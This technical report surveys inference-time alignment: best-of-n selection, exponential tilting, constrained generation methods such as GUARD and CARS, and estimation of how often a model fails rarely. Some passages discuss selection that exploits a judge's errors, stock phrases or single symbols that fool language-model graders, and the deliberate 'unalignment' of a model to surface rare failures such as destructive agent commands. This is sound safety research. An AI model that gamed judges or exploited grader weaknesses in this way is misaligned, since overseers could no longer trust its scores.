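Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, drop the assumption of independence and let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The score is a sum over neighbouring steps, and the same convergence holds. They also show how to compute the tilt in this setting. Working backward from the end of the sequence, one calculates the average of exp(beta times the remaining score) for each state. One then multiplies each transition probability by exp(beta times that step's score) and by this average at the new state,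 and rescales. The result is again a chain with short memory, so one can sample it directly, without rejection. A real language model has far too many states for this calculation.

If ties never happen, best-of-n and the tilt have identical distributions for a single draw only if the score has a maximum b and shortfalls below b follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n is then exactly the tilt with beta = (n-1)/s, because the score is a linear function of log u, which is what best-of-n always tilts toward.

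### When the judge is wrong

Best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, which can help or hurt when the scores contain errors. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad and the judge ranks every bad output above every good one. Best-of-n returns a bad output 9.5% of the time at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99.3% at n = 5,000. These rates are the same whether the judge overrates the bad outputs by a hundredth of a point or a million points. With a tilt at beta = 10, an error of a hundredth of a point would have little effect, but an error of a million points would make it return almost only bad outputs. Best-of-n also works with the heavy-tailed scores for which no tilt exists, and it never moves more than log n nats from p.

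*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses how the damage grows with n. Let epsilon be the judge's root-mean-square error on draws from p, and let all scores lie between 0 and R_max. The paper measures how far the average true score falls short of that of some better distribution, such as p restricted to correct answers. Let C be the average, under that better distribution, of its probability divided by p's. Up to constants, and once n is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

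R_max C log(R_max/epsilon) / n + epsilon sqrt(n)

The first term falls as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second rises because selection makes some outputs up to n times as likely, including those the judge overrates. The paper constructs cases where the shortfall does grow as epsilon sqrt(n), up to logarithmic factors.

Even with the ideal n, the shortfall in bad cases shrinks only as epsilon to the power 2/3, while the best possible guarantee is proportional to epsilon sqrt(C). With epsilon = 0.01, C = 10 and R_max = 1, the two guarantees are about 0.17 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Best-of-n matches the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen and the better distribution gives no output much more than C times its probability under p.

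The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalty from the first section, and it samples the result by rejection. In this report's convention, the target multiplies p(x) by

w(x) = max(0, beta (j(x) - c))

where j is the judge's score and c makes the weights average one under p. The method draws n outputs, estimates c from them, and accepts each output with probability w(x) divided by the largest possible weight. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw. The number of draws it needs is roughly proportional to beta R_max. With beta = sqrt(C)/epsilon it achieves the optimal guarantee, and with beta fixed, extra draws can't push it below its guaranteed level. The paper adds that the KL tilt can miss this guarantee at every beta.

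The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four judges and 8,192 draws per question. Each cell below gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-n.

| Judge (parameters) | GSM8K, school maths | MMLU, maths and chemistry | MATH, advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / -5.6 | -0.7 / -5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
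| Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The margins of error are about one point for GSM8K and four to six for the others, so only the difference for the weakest judge on GSM8K is clear. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best beta but didn't tune n for best-of-n. They suggest that the gaps are small because answers on these tasks are marked either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in such cases.

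Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the average true score may mean little in practice. Developers train and evaluate reward models on comparisons, so Sriraman and Block measure win rate instead, and prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal by that measure. Best-of-n fares better under win rate, which is unsurprising because both use only ranks. It can still exploit the reward model's errors, so they propose a variant that provably prevents this and keeps the best achievable statistical performance.

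### Choosing when to stop

The judge's scores keep rising after accuracy has peaked, so they can't show when n is too large. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses an existing pool of samples to estimate how well best-of-n would do at each n. The estimates remain valid in large samples even if the fitted model of true quality is wrong.

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs that have both judge scores and true scores. It converts the judge's scores to percentiles and searches for the setting at which average true quality stops improving. For a tilt, the derivative of average true quality with respect to beta is the covariance, under q, between true quality and the score, so the two are uncorrelated at the best beta. For best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that the average of true quality over the winners, weighted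 by 1 + n log u, is zero, where u is the winner's percentile on a 0-to-1 scale.

This search relies on a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose outputs are good between the judge's 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and bad elsewhere. Best-of-n then returns a good output 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 30% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 100. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises with the judge's percentile up to some point and falls after it, which is the usual picture of a judge that fails only on the outputs it scores highest.

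They tested this idea on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt, making true quality fall as the judge's score rose among the top-scoring answers. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen beta had an average true score about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test with small trained judges, tuning n or beta again avoided the decline in true quality. When a judge's scores were always at odds with true quality, the best setting was beta = 0, which leaves p unchanged.

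Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also find that soft selection helps most when the judge is poor. Their theory measures the judge's error by

(1/beta) log E_p[exp(beta (h - j)^2)]

where h is the true score. This equals the mean squared error as beta approaches zero and the largest squared error as beta goes to infinity. In the previous section's example, where the judge is wrong by two points on one output in 1,000, it rises from 0.004 at beta near zero to 3.3 at beta = 10.

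### Training on the outputs that selection keeps

Developers often run the selection once and fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, instead of selecting again for every question. Anil and colleagues call the general scheme GRAFT, for generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning. Developers draw a batch of outputs, keep some by a rule that favours higher scores, and train the model on those with the ordinary training objective.

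The kept outputs provably follow the solution of a KL-penalised problem with a reshaped score. Up to the factor beta, the reshaped score of x is the log of the probability that the selection rule keeps x. This result is partly a matter of definition, because any distribution r that assigns zero probability to outputs that p never produces is a tilt of p toward log(r/p). It is useful because, for rules that depend only on the score and its rank in the batch, the reshaped score never falls as the original score rises.

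Keeping the top K of M draws, for example, gives the reshaped score

log of the sum, for k from 0 to K-1, of (M-1 choose k) u^(M-1-k) (1-u)^k

The sum is the probability that fewer than K of the other draws score higher than x. With K = M, the rule keeps every draw, so there is no tilt. With K = 1, the expression is (M-1) log u, the same as for best-of-M. Keeping a larger fraction of the draws weakens the tilt, so this fraction controls the tilt's strength, as beta does in exponential tilting.

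A selection rule can also encourage variety. Where the criterion is simply whether a molecule is stable, Anil and colleagues discard the unstable molecules and keep one copy of each distinct stable one. If a molecule appears many times in a batch, each copy has a small chance of being the one kept, which cancels the higher probability that p gives the molecule. Among molecules common enough to appear repeatedly, the result is close to uniform, much like the target that MARA sets by changing the reward.

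GRAFT is particularly convenient for diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise in many steps. Computing the probability of a finished output is intractable for these models, so a trainer can't evaluate the KL penalty directly. Training on the kept outputs imposes the penalty without computing it.

A variant called P-GRAFT trains only the earlier, noisier steps and uses the original model for the rest. It assigns each unfinished output the score of the final result. This score is imprecise because the same unfinished output can lead to different results. In the molecule task, the average variance of the final score given the current state was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. However, the distributions at noisier steps are simpler to learn. On the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, P-GRAFT improved an automatic measure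 of how well images match their prompts by 8.81% relative to the original model.

Repeating the cycle strengthens the selection quickly. If each of ten outputs is already the best of ten, the best of them is the best of 100. If training reproduced the kept distribution perfectly, three rounds of best-of-10 would match best-of-1,000, with only ten draws per training example in each round. Real training is imperfect, and an output that the model stops producing in one round can't be selected in the next.

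## Text that must satisfy a hard constraint

Some conditions allow no exceptions. For example, a database query has to parse, and a children's app may ban certain words. The texts that meet the condition should usually keep the same relative probabilities they have under p. If E is the set of these texts, the target is then p(x|E), the limit of the tilt as beta goes to infinity.

Exponential tilting guarantees a hard constraint only in the limit of infinite beta. If the score is 1 for texts that meet the constraint and 0 for all others, tilting divides the odds of failure by exp(beta). If the original model p meets the constraint once in 435 draws, the tilted model fails 1.9% of the time at beta = 10 and about once in 1.1 million draws at beta = 20. A service producing a billion texts a day at beta = 20 would violate the constraint about 900 times daily.

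Many users could accept one failure in a million, but that rate applies to the exact tilt, which training only approximates. A language model also computes token probabilities by exponentiating internal scores, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning therefore can't eliminate any text that p could produce, whatever the training method. Filtering samples from p guarantees that every text satisfies the constraint, and the output follows p(x|E) exactly, but in this example it takes 435 draws per text.

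### Why a model can't just learn the rule

Blocking forbidden tokens as the model writes is a shortcut that guarantees the condition but distorts the distribution. Suppose half of p's texts open with a passage about mosquitoes, and 90% of those later contain the word "malaria", while the other half never contain it. If "malaria" is banned, about 9% of the texts in p(x|E) open with mosquitoes. Blocking the word when it comes up leaves that share at 50%, because the model has already written the opening by then.

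To generate openings with the right probabilities, a model would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that a continuation sampled from p would meet the condition. As with other tilts, computing this weight requires averaging over every possible continuation, which generally can't be done exactly.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no general method can sample from p(x|E) token by token in a reasonable time. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof uses a model p that generates a logical formula followed by an assignment of true or false to each of its variables. A text is in E if the assignment makes the formula true, which is easy to check. Under p(x|E), a formula can appear only if some assignment satisfies it. If a model could generate p(x|E) token by token in a reasonable time,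 one could quickly determine whether any formula has a solution by checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero, which would contradict the conjecture.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a condition as simple as banning a word is intractable. Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no method for such cases and doubt that one exists. Some cases are easy. If the text must start with a given phrase, one supplies the phrase and lets p continue.

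### Training a proposal, then filtering it

In practice, one can train a model m to approximate p(x|E) and then filter its output. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) provides the training method. Users specify averages over all outputs, for example that every biography should be about a scientist and half should be about women. The closest distribution to p with those averages is a tilt with a separate strength for each feature. A share of 50% needs only a finite strength, but a share of 100% needs an infinite one, which the paper approximates with a large number.

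They then trained a version of GPT-2 toward this target. The share of scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and the share of women from 7.4% to 28.8%. In 17 other experiments with hard conditions, such as including a given word, average success was still below 100% when training stopped.

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, adds the filter. It draws from m until a text meets the condition, then returns that text. The output always satisfies the condition, but it follows m(x|E) instead of p(x|E), because the filter doesn't correct the relative probabilities inside E. In the coin example, this would discard runs with fewer than 80 heads but skip the second step, which corrected the overshoot.

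One number controls both the speed of this procedure and the accuracy of its output. For any text x in E, m(x) equals m(E) times m(x|E), so

log(p(x|E)/m(x)) = log(p(x|E)/m(x|E)) - log m(E)

Averaging over draws from p(x|E) gives the theorem:

KL(p(x|E)||m) = KL(p(x|E)||m(x|E)) - log m(E)

The divergence from the target to the trained model equals the divergence from the target to the final output plus −ln m(E), where m(E) is the acceptance rate. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. If training reduces the total to 1.5 nats, at least 22% of draws pass the filter, and the divergence from the target to the output is at most 1.5 nats. For the 80% coin, the total is 1.60 nats, of which 1.02 is distortion in the output and 0.58 comes from rejected runs.

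The theorem doesn't determine how the total splits between the terms. Using p itself as the proposal puts the whole total in the second term, so the output is perfect but slow to generate. A model that always returned the same acceptable text would be fast, but it would be useless because its output never varied.

Here, unlike in standard reinforcement learning, the target is the first argument of the divergence, so the divergence is infinite if p can produce some text in E that m cannot.

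There are three ways to get a proposal:

- Prompting asks p for what is wanted, as in "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", and needs no training.
- Supervised fine-tuning draws from p, keeps the texts in E and trains on them.
- Distributional policy gradient (DPG), the algorithm Khalifa and colleagues adapted, draws from m as it learns. Each text in E gets the weight p(x)/(p(E) m(x)), every other text gets zero, and each update raises a text's log probability in proportion to its weight.

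Fine-tuning and DPG both minimise KL(p(x|E)||m), but DPG finds more usable examples as m improves. At the start, DPG finds as few as p does, so Kim and colleagues first fine-tune m on texts from the prompted model that satisfy the constraint.

### A required word and a happy ending

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model, had to include "amazing" in a 30-token text. Without further training, it did so in 0.23% of draws, or one in 435. After warm-started DPG with a budget of 800,000 draws, it did so in 41.6%, or one in 2.4. Ignoring the computation for the training updates, the trained model requires fewer draws in total, including those used in training, after about 1,850 successful outputs.

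The divergence from the target to GUARD's final output was 0.63 nats. Kim and colleagues call this minimal distortion, which is fair when it is spread over 30 tokens, but it is noticeable for whole texts. A typical text from the target is only about half as likely under GUARD as under the target itself.

Supervised fine-tuning improved at first, then levelled off. Its 800,000 draws from p would have yielded only about 1,800 examples. Warm-started DPG beat every fine-tuned model on both acceptance rate and closeness to the target. Prompting gave a high acceptance rate, but its filtered output was much further from the target. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of the text, whereas the word was spread fairly evenly in the target.

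Kim and colleagues also tried a crude sampler that samples from p and forces "amazing" as the last token if the word hasn't appeared. Every text then contains the word, but the sampler's divergence from the target is 6.06 nats, almost the same as the 6.07 nats (log 435) for unfiltered p. The figures are close because the sampler changes only the last token, so it produces texts where "amazing" appears without being forced about as rarely as p does.

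The second experiment used GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories. The model received one of five gloomy two-sentence openings and had to end the story happily, meaning a classifier had to score the last sentence above 0.98 for joy. Only 0.5% of the base model's stories met this constraint. GUARD raised the rate to 30.6%, so an acceptable story took an average of 3.3 draws instead of 200. DPG was again closer to the target than fine-tuning or prompting. Stories from the prompted model turned cheerful abruptly and early, while GUARD's followed roughly the same emotional course as stories from the target.

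The next table compares the variety of texts that passed the filter. Overlap measures how many two-word or five-word sequences a text shares with others from the same source, and similarity measures how close texts are in meaning. Lower numbers mean more variety.

| Task and source | Two-word overlap | Five-word overlap | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": target | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
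| "Amazing": GUARD | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "Amazing": prompting | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending: target | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Happy ending: GUARD | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Happy ending: prompting | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

GUARD kept nearly all of the target's variety. But both tasks used small models and short texts, and p met the condition often enough for DPG to learn something even without the warm start.

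### Paying for more accuracy

A user who finds GUARD's distortion too large can reduce it by rejecting more draws. Exact rejection isn't available, because nobody knows an upper bound on p(x)/m(x) for a trained model. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, get around this by choosing a cap c and accepting each text in E with probability

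min(1, p(x)/(c m(x)))

This method is called quasi-rejection sampling. Texts whose ratio exceeds c appear too rarely in the output, and the total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that the target gives to those texts. When c is close to zero, the method accepts every text in E, as GUARD's filter does. As c grows, the output distribution approaches p(x|E) and the acceptance rate falls. Unlike with MCMC, we can estimate the method's error, using weighted draws from m.

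Eikema and colleagues applied rejection sampling to a biography model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained. The model wrote about scientists 69% of the time and women 27% of the time. Accepting one draw in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, and accepting one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. The share of scientists probably stayed below 100% because the target was a tilt of finite strength.

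Kim and colleagues tested the same correction on the word "amazing", starting from a deliberately poor proposal. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as the plain filter, and cutting it by 90% took almost 10 times as many. An MCMC method using the same proposal needed 10 and 50 times as many for the same reductions. They measured divergence only by where the word fell in the text, so the results don't cover other kinds of distortion.

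For some conditions, one can sample p(x|E) exactly without training anything. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) considers rules such as a programming language's grammar, where software can detect that a partial text has no valid completion. Its method, CARS, draws texts from p and records every invalid next token at each point in the text. It then excludes those continuations from all later draws and rescales the remaining probabilities. The accepted texts still follow p(x|E), and the acceptance rate can only rise.

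In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to write 100 distinct valid molecules. CARS needed 183 draws on average, and plain filtering needed 793. On database queries, exact methods such as CARS gave the right result about 57% to 58% of the time, compared with 52.5% for blocking invalid tokens, so the distortion from blocking reduces accuracy in practice.

CARS works poorly when a text can't violate the constraint until near its end. Requiring the word "amazing" is an example, because the word can still appear at the end. Each failed draw then rules out almost nothing, so a trained proposal works better.

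### When successes are too rare to learn from

If p meets the condition once in a million draws, 800,000 draws have a 45% chance of containing no success. In that case, fine-tuning would have no data, and DPG would give every draw a weight of zero and learn nothing. The rarest word that Khalifa and colleagues tried, "amusing", appeared about once in 17,000 texts.

If the model rarely satisfies the constraint unprompted, a prompt can help, provided the model can follow it at least some of the time. But the prompt also affects which kinds of success the model is trained on first. DPG gives more weight to successes that the prompted model produces too rarely, but only if they appear in the samples.

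It would also be hard to tell how much is missing. Kim and colleagues measured the divergence from the target using about a million draws from p, which left 2,300 texts containing "amazing". For a one-in-a-million condition, the same number of draws would leave about one. Estimates based on draws from m can't reveal successes that m practically never produces, as in the two-sided coin example. The filter would still guarantee the condition, but nobody could check whether the text resembled what p would have written.

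Kruszewski and colleagues show how training can worsen results in the hardest cases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and tested it on 200 theorems. With a filter, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of many attempts passes.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
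| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (beta = 10) | 60.7% | 87.0% |

Standard reinforcement learning made the filter faster on most theorems but left more theorems unproved. Kruszewski and colleagues' method trains toward p(x|E) with a divergence that can be set anywhere between the two directions of KL. With a setting nearer to GUARD's direction, the share of theorems proved within 256 attempts rose to 88.5%. That is only four more theorems than before training, but 15 more than with GRPO without a penalty.

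### When the checker is wrong

The guarantee is only that the checker accepts the text, which may still fail the intended constraint. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. In one of their examples, the prompted model's story opens with an uncle who is ill and can't afford health care. He never recovers, but the classifier accepted the closing line, "Best of luck! Ever!", as a happy ending.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because each accepted text has the same chance of being a mistake however many the filter rejected before it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on programming problems, using a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. For several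 of them, the problem was so severe that even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, because wrong programs are more likely to pass the filter on problems that need many attempts.

Rare conditions make the problem much worse. If p satisfies the true condition once in 435 draws and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the other texts, 81% of accepted texts are wrong. A checker is useful only if its false-positive rate is well below the rate of true successes.

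Many checkers make frequent errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones on a set of maths problems. At those rates, if half of the generative model p's answers are right, 71% of the accepted answers are right. If 10% of p's answers are right, the accepted share that is right falls to 22%, and if 1% are right, it falls to 2.5%.

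The review also reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can fool language-model judges, with an average false-positive rate of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. Staying close to p gives some protection. The ratio of such tricks to real successes is the same under p(x|E) as under p, whereas training that only maximises the score does nothing to keep the tricks rare. The protection fails when real successes are rarer than the tricks under p.

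Wrongly rejecting good texts harms the guarantee less than accepting bad ones, but it requires extra draws and removes those good texts from the output. *Checking the Checkers* describes one maths grader that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Those rates come from tests with artificially corrupted answers, so they may not hold for real ones. If they did, 77% of accepted answers would be right when p is right 10% of the time, but any style of correct answer that the grader consistently rejects would disappear.

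## Estimating how often a language model produces rare outputs

The earlier sections mostly used tilting and rejection to produce outputs that meet a criterion. Safety testing often needs a number instead, namely how likely a model is to fail on a given prompt. E is now the set of failures, and the aim is to estimate p(E) when it is too small to show up in ordinary testing. The prompt stays fixed, so all the randomness comes from how the model samples its tokens. (The next section turns to rare inputs.)

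The obvious method is to draw n outputs and count the failures. The relative standard error is sqrt((1 - p(E))/(n p(E))), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p(E) draws, or 10^11 for a one-in-a-billion failure. Estimating the rate to within a factor of ten takes only about 3/p(E) draws, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 draws can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. Much lower rates still matter for a popular product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about 2,500 times a day.

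### Tilting a story model toward hard-to-read text

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply the exponential tilt directly. Their reference model p is TinyStories-8M, a network with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and the failure is text that children would find very hard to read. The score is the automated readability index:

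f = 4.71 (characters/words) + 0.5 (words/sentences) - 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. Every completion is 100 tokens long and continues the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a big forest. A repeat of the analysis uses the completion's log probability as the score.

They tilt p at ten strengths in each direction to reach both very hard and very easy text. They sample each tilt with the kind of Markov chain described in the first section, which cuts the current completion at a random point, samples a new ending from p, and accepts or rejects it according to the change in score.

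The chain begins with a weak tilt and moves to a stronger one after a fixed number of steps, so each stage starts near its target. The technique, called transition path sampling, comes from simulations of molecules. It only requires making the model continue a given text, so an outside researcher could use it without access to the model's weights.

The next task is to get from 20 tilted samples back to probabilities under p. A single tilt would require its own normalising constant Z, which nobody knows. Dorman and colleagues pool all the samples, including some drawn directly from p, and use a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). Let a_k be the share of the pool that comes from the tilt with strength beta_k, and let Z_k be that tilt's normalising constant. MBAR treats the pool as draws from one mixture and gives each text the weight

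w(x) = 1 / (sum over k of a_k exp(beta_k f(x)) / Z_k)

This is the probability of x under p divided by its probability under the mixture. The constants must satisfy

Z_j = average over the pool of w(x) exp(beta_j f(x))

for every tilt j. There is one equation for each unknown constant, and the untilted samples fix the scale because their Z is 1. A computer solves the equations together, and the estimate of p(E) is then the sum of the weights of the texts in E, divided by the number of texts in the pool. Mixing the 80% and 20% coins in the two-sided coin example was a simple case of this approach, with two tilts whose constants were already known.

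MBAR works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores, because it uses the overlap to estimate the ratio between their normalising constants. Dorman and colleagues required an estimated overlap of at least 3% between neighbours, and their tilts met this requirement.

### What the tilted samples added

The tilted runs produced about 8 million completions. Each step rewrote only about 50 tokens on average, so the runs generated roughly 400 million new tokens. The comparison sample of 4.2 million completions, drawn directly from p, used about 420 million tokens.

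With the same amount of computation, the tilted runs could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. In the tails, direct sampling produced few or no completions in many score ranges, while the tilted runs produced completions throughout. The direct samples covered only about the same range of readability scores as the training stories, and the tilted samples extended well beyond it. Scores under p were far from normally distributed, so estimating tail probabilities by fitting a normal curve to ordinary samples would have been misleading.

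The researchers discarded the first 10% of each chain, since a new chain still reflects its starting text. They compared parallel chains at each strength using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which approaches 1 when chains agree, and dropped any strength where it reached 1.1. About 7 million of the 8 million completions remained. They computed error bars by repeatedly resampling whole chains and recalculating everything.

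Dorman and colleagues also compared the final estimates with those from only the first half of each run. In parts of the tails, doubling the run changed the estimate by nearly its full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. The change was often comparable to the half-width of the error bars, so the error bars alone understate the uncertainty. The new estimates also could not be checked independently, because there were no direct samples in the range they cover.

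Many of the extreme completions were highly repetitive. In one, a character called "Trurururu" appears, and the text soon turns into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The readability index partly explains this, because its score rises with the number of characters per word. In a text of 50 words averaging four letters, replacing one word with a 100-letter string adds about nine points. The tilt also exposed a quirk of the model, which gave such text a fairly high probability even though nothing like it appears in the training stories. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on repetition when the text becomes unfamiliar. Repetition is also easier to detect early than a high index score, because software can count repeated tokens as the model writes and stop it, whereas the index needs several complete sentences.

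At strong tilts, chains often got stuck on the same repetitive texts, because almost any new ending would score lower and the chain would reject it. Capping the score at 15 reduced the problem. Cutting at a random point also makes the start of a text hard to change. A cut near the beginning discards nearly everything that made the text extreme, so the replacement is usually ordinary and the chain rejects it.

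A yes-or-no event gives the chain no guidance, so Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting toward a graded score that stands in for the event, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. An imperfect score doesn't bias the estimate in principle, because the estimate is still for the original event, but a poor one leaves few examples of the event in the pool.

### Training a model to fail more often

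In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make small changes to the model's parameters until the changed model, m, produces the failure often, instead of sampling from a tilt. They then draw from m and give each failure x the importance weight p(x)/m(x). The average of these weights, counting non-failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p(E) as long as m can produce every failure that p can.

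The paper splits the variance of this estimate into two parts. With n draws from m, the variance divided by p(E)^2 is

(1/n) [ (1 - m(E))/m(E) + D/m(E) ]

where D is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (p(x|E)/m(x|E) - 1)^2 over draws from m(x|E). The (1 - m(E))/m(E) term is event scarcity, which is large when m rarely fails. The D/m(E) term comes from uneven weights, and is large when m's failures occur in different proportions from p's. Kim and colleagues' theorem for GUARD split a KL divergence along the same lines.

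The two parts trade off in the coin-toss example. For at least 80 heads in 100 tosses, a fair coin gives an event scarcity of 1.8 billion and a D of zero. The 80% coin lowers event scarcity to 0.79, but its uneven weights add 4.4, for a total of about 5.2. Most of this total comes from the coin's tendency to overshoot 80, so making the event still more common would not help unless the weights also became more even.

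Yang and colleagues define the event E with a yes-or-no test, such as whether an agent deleted important data, and use a separate score to guide the search. The test can't guide the search when no draw triggers the event. The ideal guide would be the probability that a partial text will end in E, but this is as hard to compute here as in the previous section. So they use a rough guide, called a surrogate, that they can calculate from the model's token probabilities at every step.

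A surrogate that is too broad is safer than one that is too narrow. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. A surrogate that encourages only the command would also produce many attempts without the permissions. These attempts waste draws, but the exact test gives them zero weight. If, however, the surrogate encourages only one of several destructive commands, m may almost never produce the others, and the estimate will usually be too low.

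Training maximises the average of the surrogate minus lambda times a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence from m's next-token distribution to p's, summed over token positions, and its average over texts from m is KL(m||p). The training objective resembles J from the first section, with lambda as the penalty weight, but its optimum isn't a tilt of p because the surrogate depends on m's token probabilities as well as on the text.

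D is hard to penalise directly, even though it appears in the variance, because the failures that contribute most to it are those to which m gives too little probability. These are usually missing from any batch drawn from m. KL(m||p) is much easier to measure because it depends mostly on texts that m produces. Penalising it helps keep m from concentrating its probability on a few failures, but it can't restore a kind of failure that the surrogate has steered m away from.

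### Adjusting the penalty during training

No fixed penalty suits every event. If it is too weak, m collapses onto a few failures and the estimate is far too low. If it is too strong, m hardly ever fails. Iterative Unalignment therefore changes lambda as it goes, using the effective sample size. For a batch of B weights, the ratio it tracks is

(sum of weights)^2 / (B times the sum of squared weights)

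The ratio is 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/B if one dominates. The method raises lambda when the ratio is below a target and lowers it when the ratio is above the target. Until 10% of the draws are failures, it computes the ratio from the weights of the whole batch, with a target of 0.005. After that, it uses only the weights of the failures, with a target of 0.1.

With the batches of 128 used in the main tests, the first ratio can't be lower than 1/128, or about 0.008, which is above its target. So at these settings the penalty can only weaken until failures become common, and only after that can the feedback also strengthen it. Even then, as in the two-sided coin example, a batch can look fine while m misses a whole route to E, and Yang and colleagues say that the ratio can't certify coverage of failures that haven't appeared.

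### Testing on events with known probabilities

Checking estimates of very small probabilities requires events whose true probabilities can be found another way. Yang and colleagues mainly use the event that a particular token appears anywhere in a short text. For each text drawn from p, they add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each position up to and including its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears. Every draw contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, and the same draws can be used for every token in the vocabulary. With about a million draws, they estimated one probability of 4 × 10^-9 to within 0.74%.

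The full set has 319 combinations of model, text length and event, with event probabilities as low as about 10^-9. Most involve a single token. Ten require three tokens, in either a fixed order or any order, and 63 use a simple profanity classifier. The models are GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion.

The paper measures error in factors of ten. An estimate that is ten times too high or too low has an error of 1. The paper reports the 95th percentile of this error over repeated estimates, so a reported figure of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

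Relative squared error is more familiar than the logarithmic measure but works poorly here. An estimator that always returns zero has a relative squared error of only 1, while a single estimate 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. Such large overestimates may also be too rare to appear in a test, which would make a bad estimator look good. For safety purposes, confidently reporting a risk as far smaller than it is is the worse mistake, and the logarithmic measure penalises it properly.

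For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten took about 1,100 draws from the trained proposal, compared with 92 million from p. Training the proposal took about 38,000 further draws plus the weight updates. With training included, the method took about 37 minutes of GPU time per event, while counting occurrences in draws from p would have taken about 25 days, roughly 950 times as long. Across text lengths and accuracy targets, the average speedup for events in this range was always above 800.

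These gains depend heavily on how rare the event is. When estimating p(E) to within a factor of ten, the method spends nearly all of its computation on training. Training takes the same amount of computation for a one-in-a-thousand event as for a one-in-a-billion event, while the computation needed for counting grows in proportion to 1/p(E). For ten-token texts, training takes as long as about 46,000 ordinary draws, so the method saves time only for events rarer than roughly one in 15,000. For one three-token event with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times as much computation as counting.

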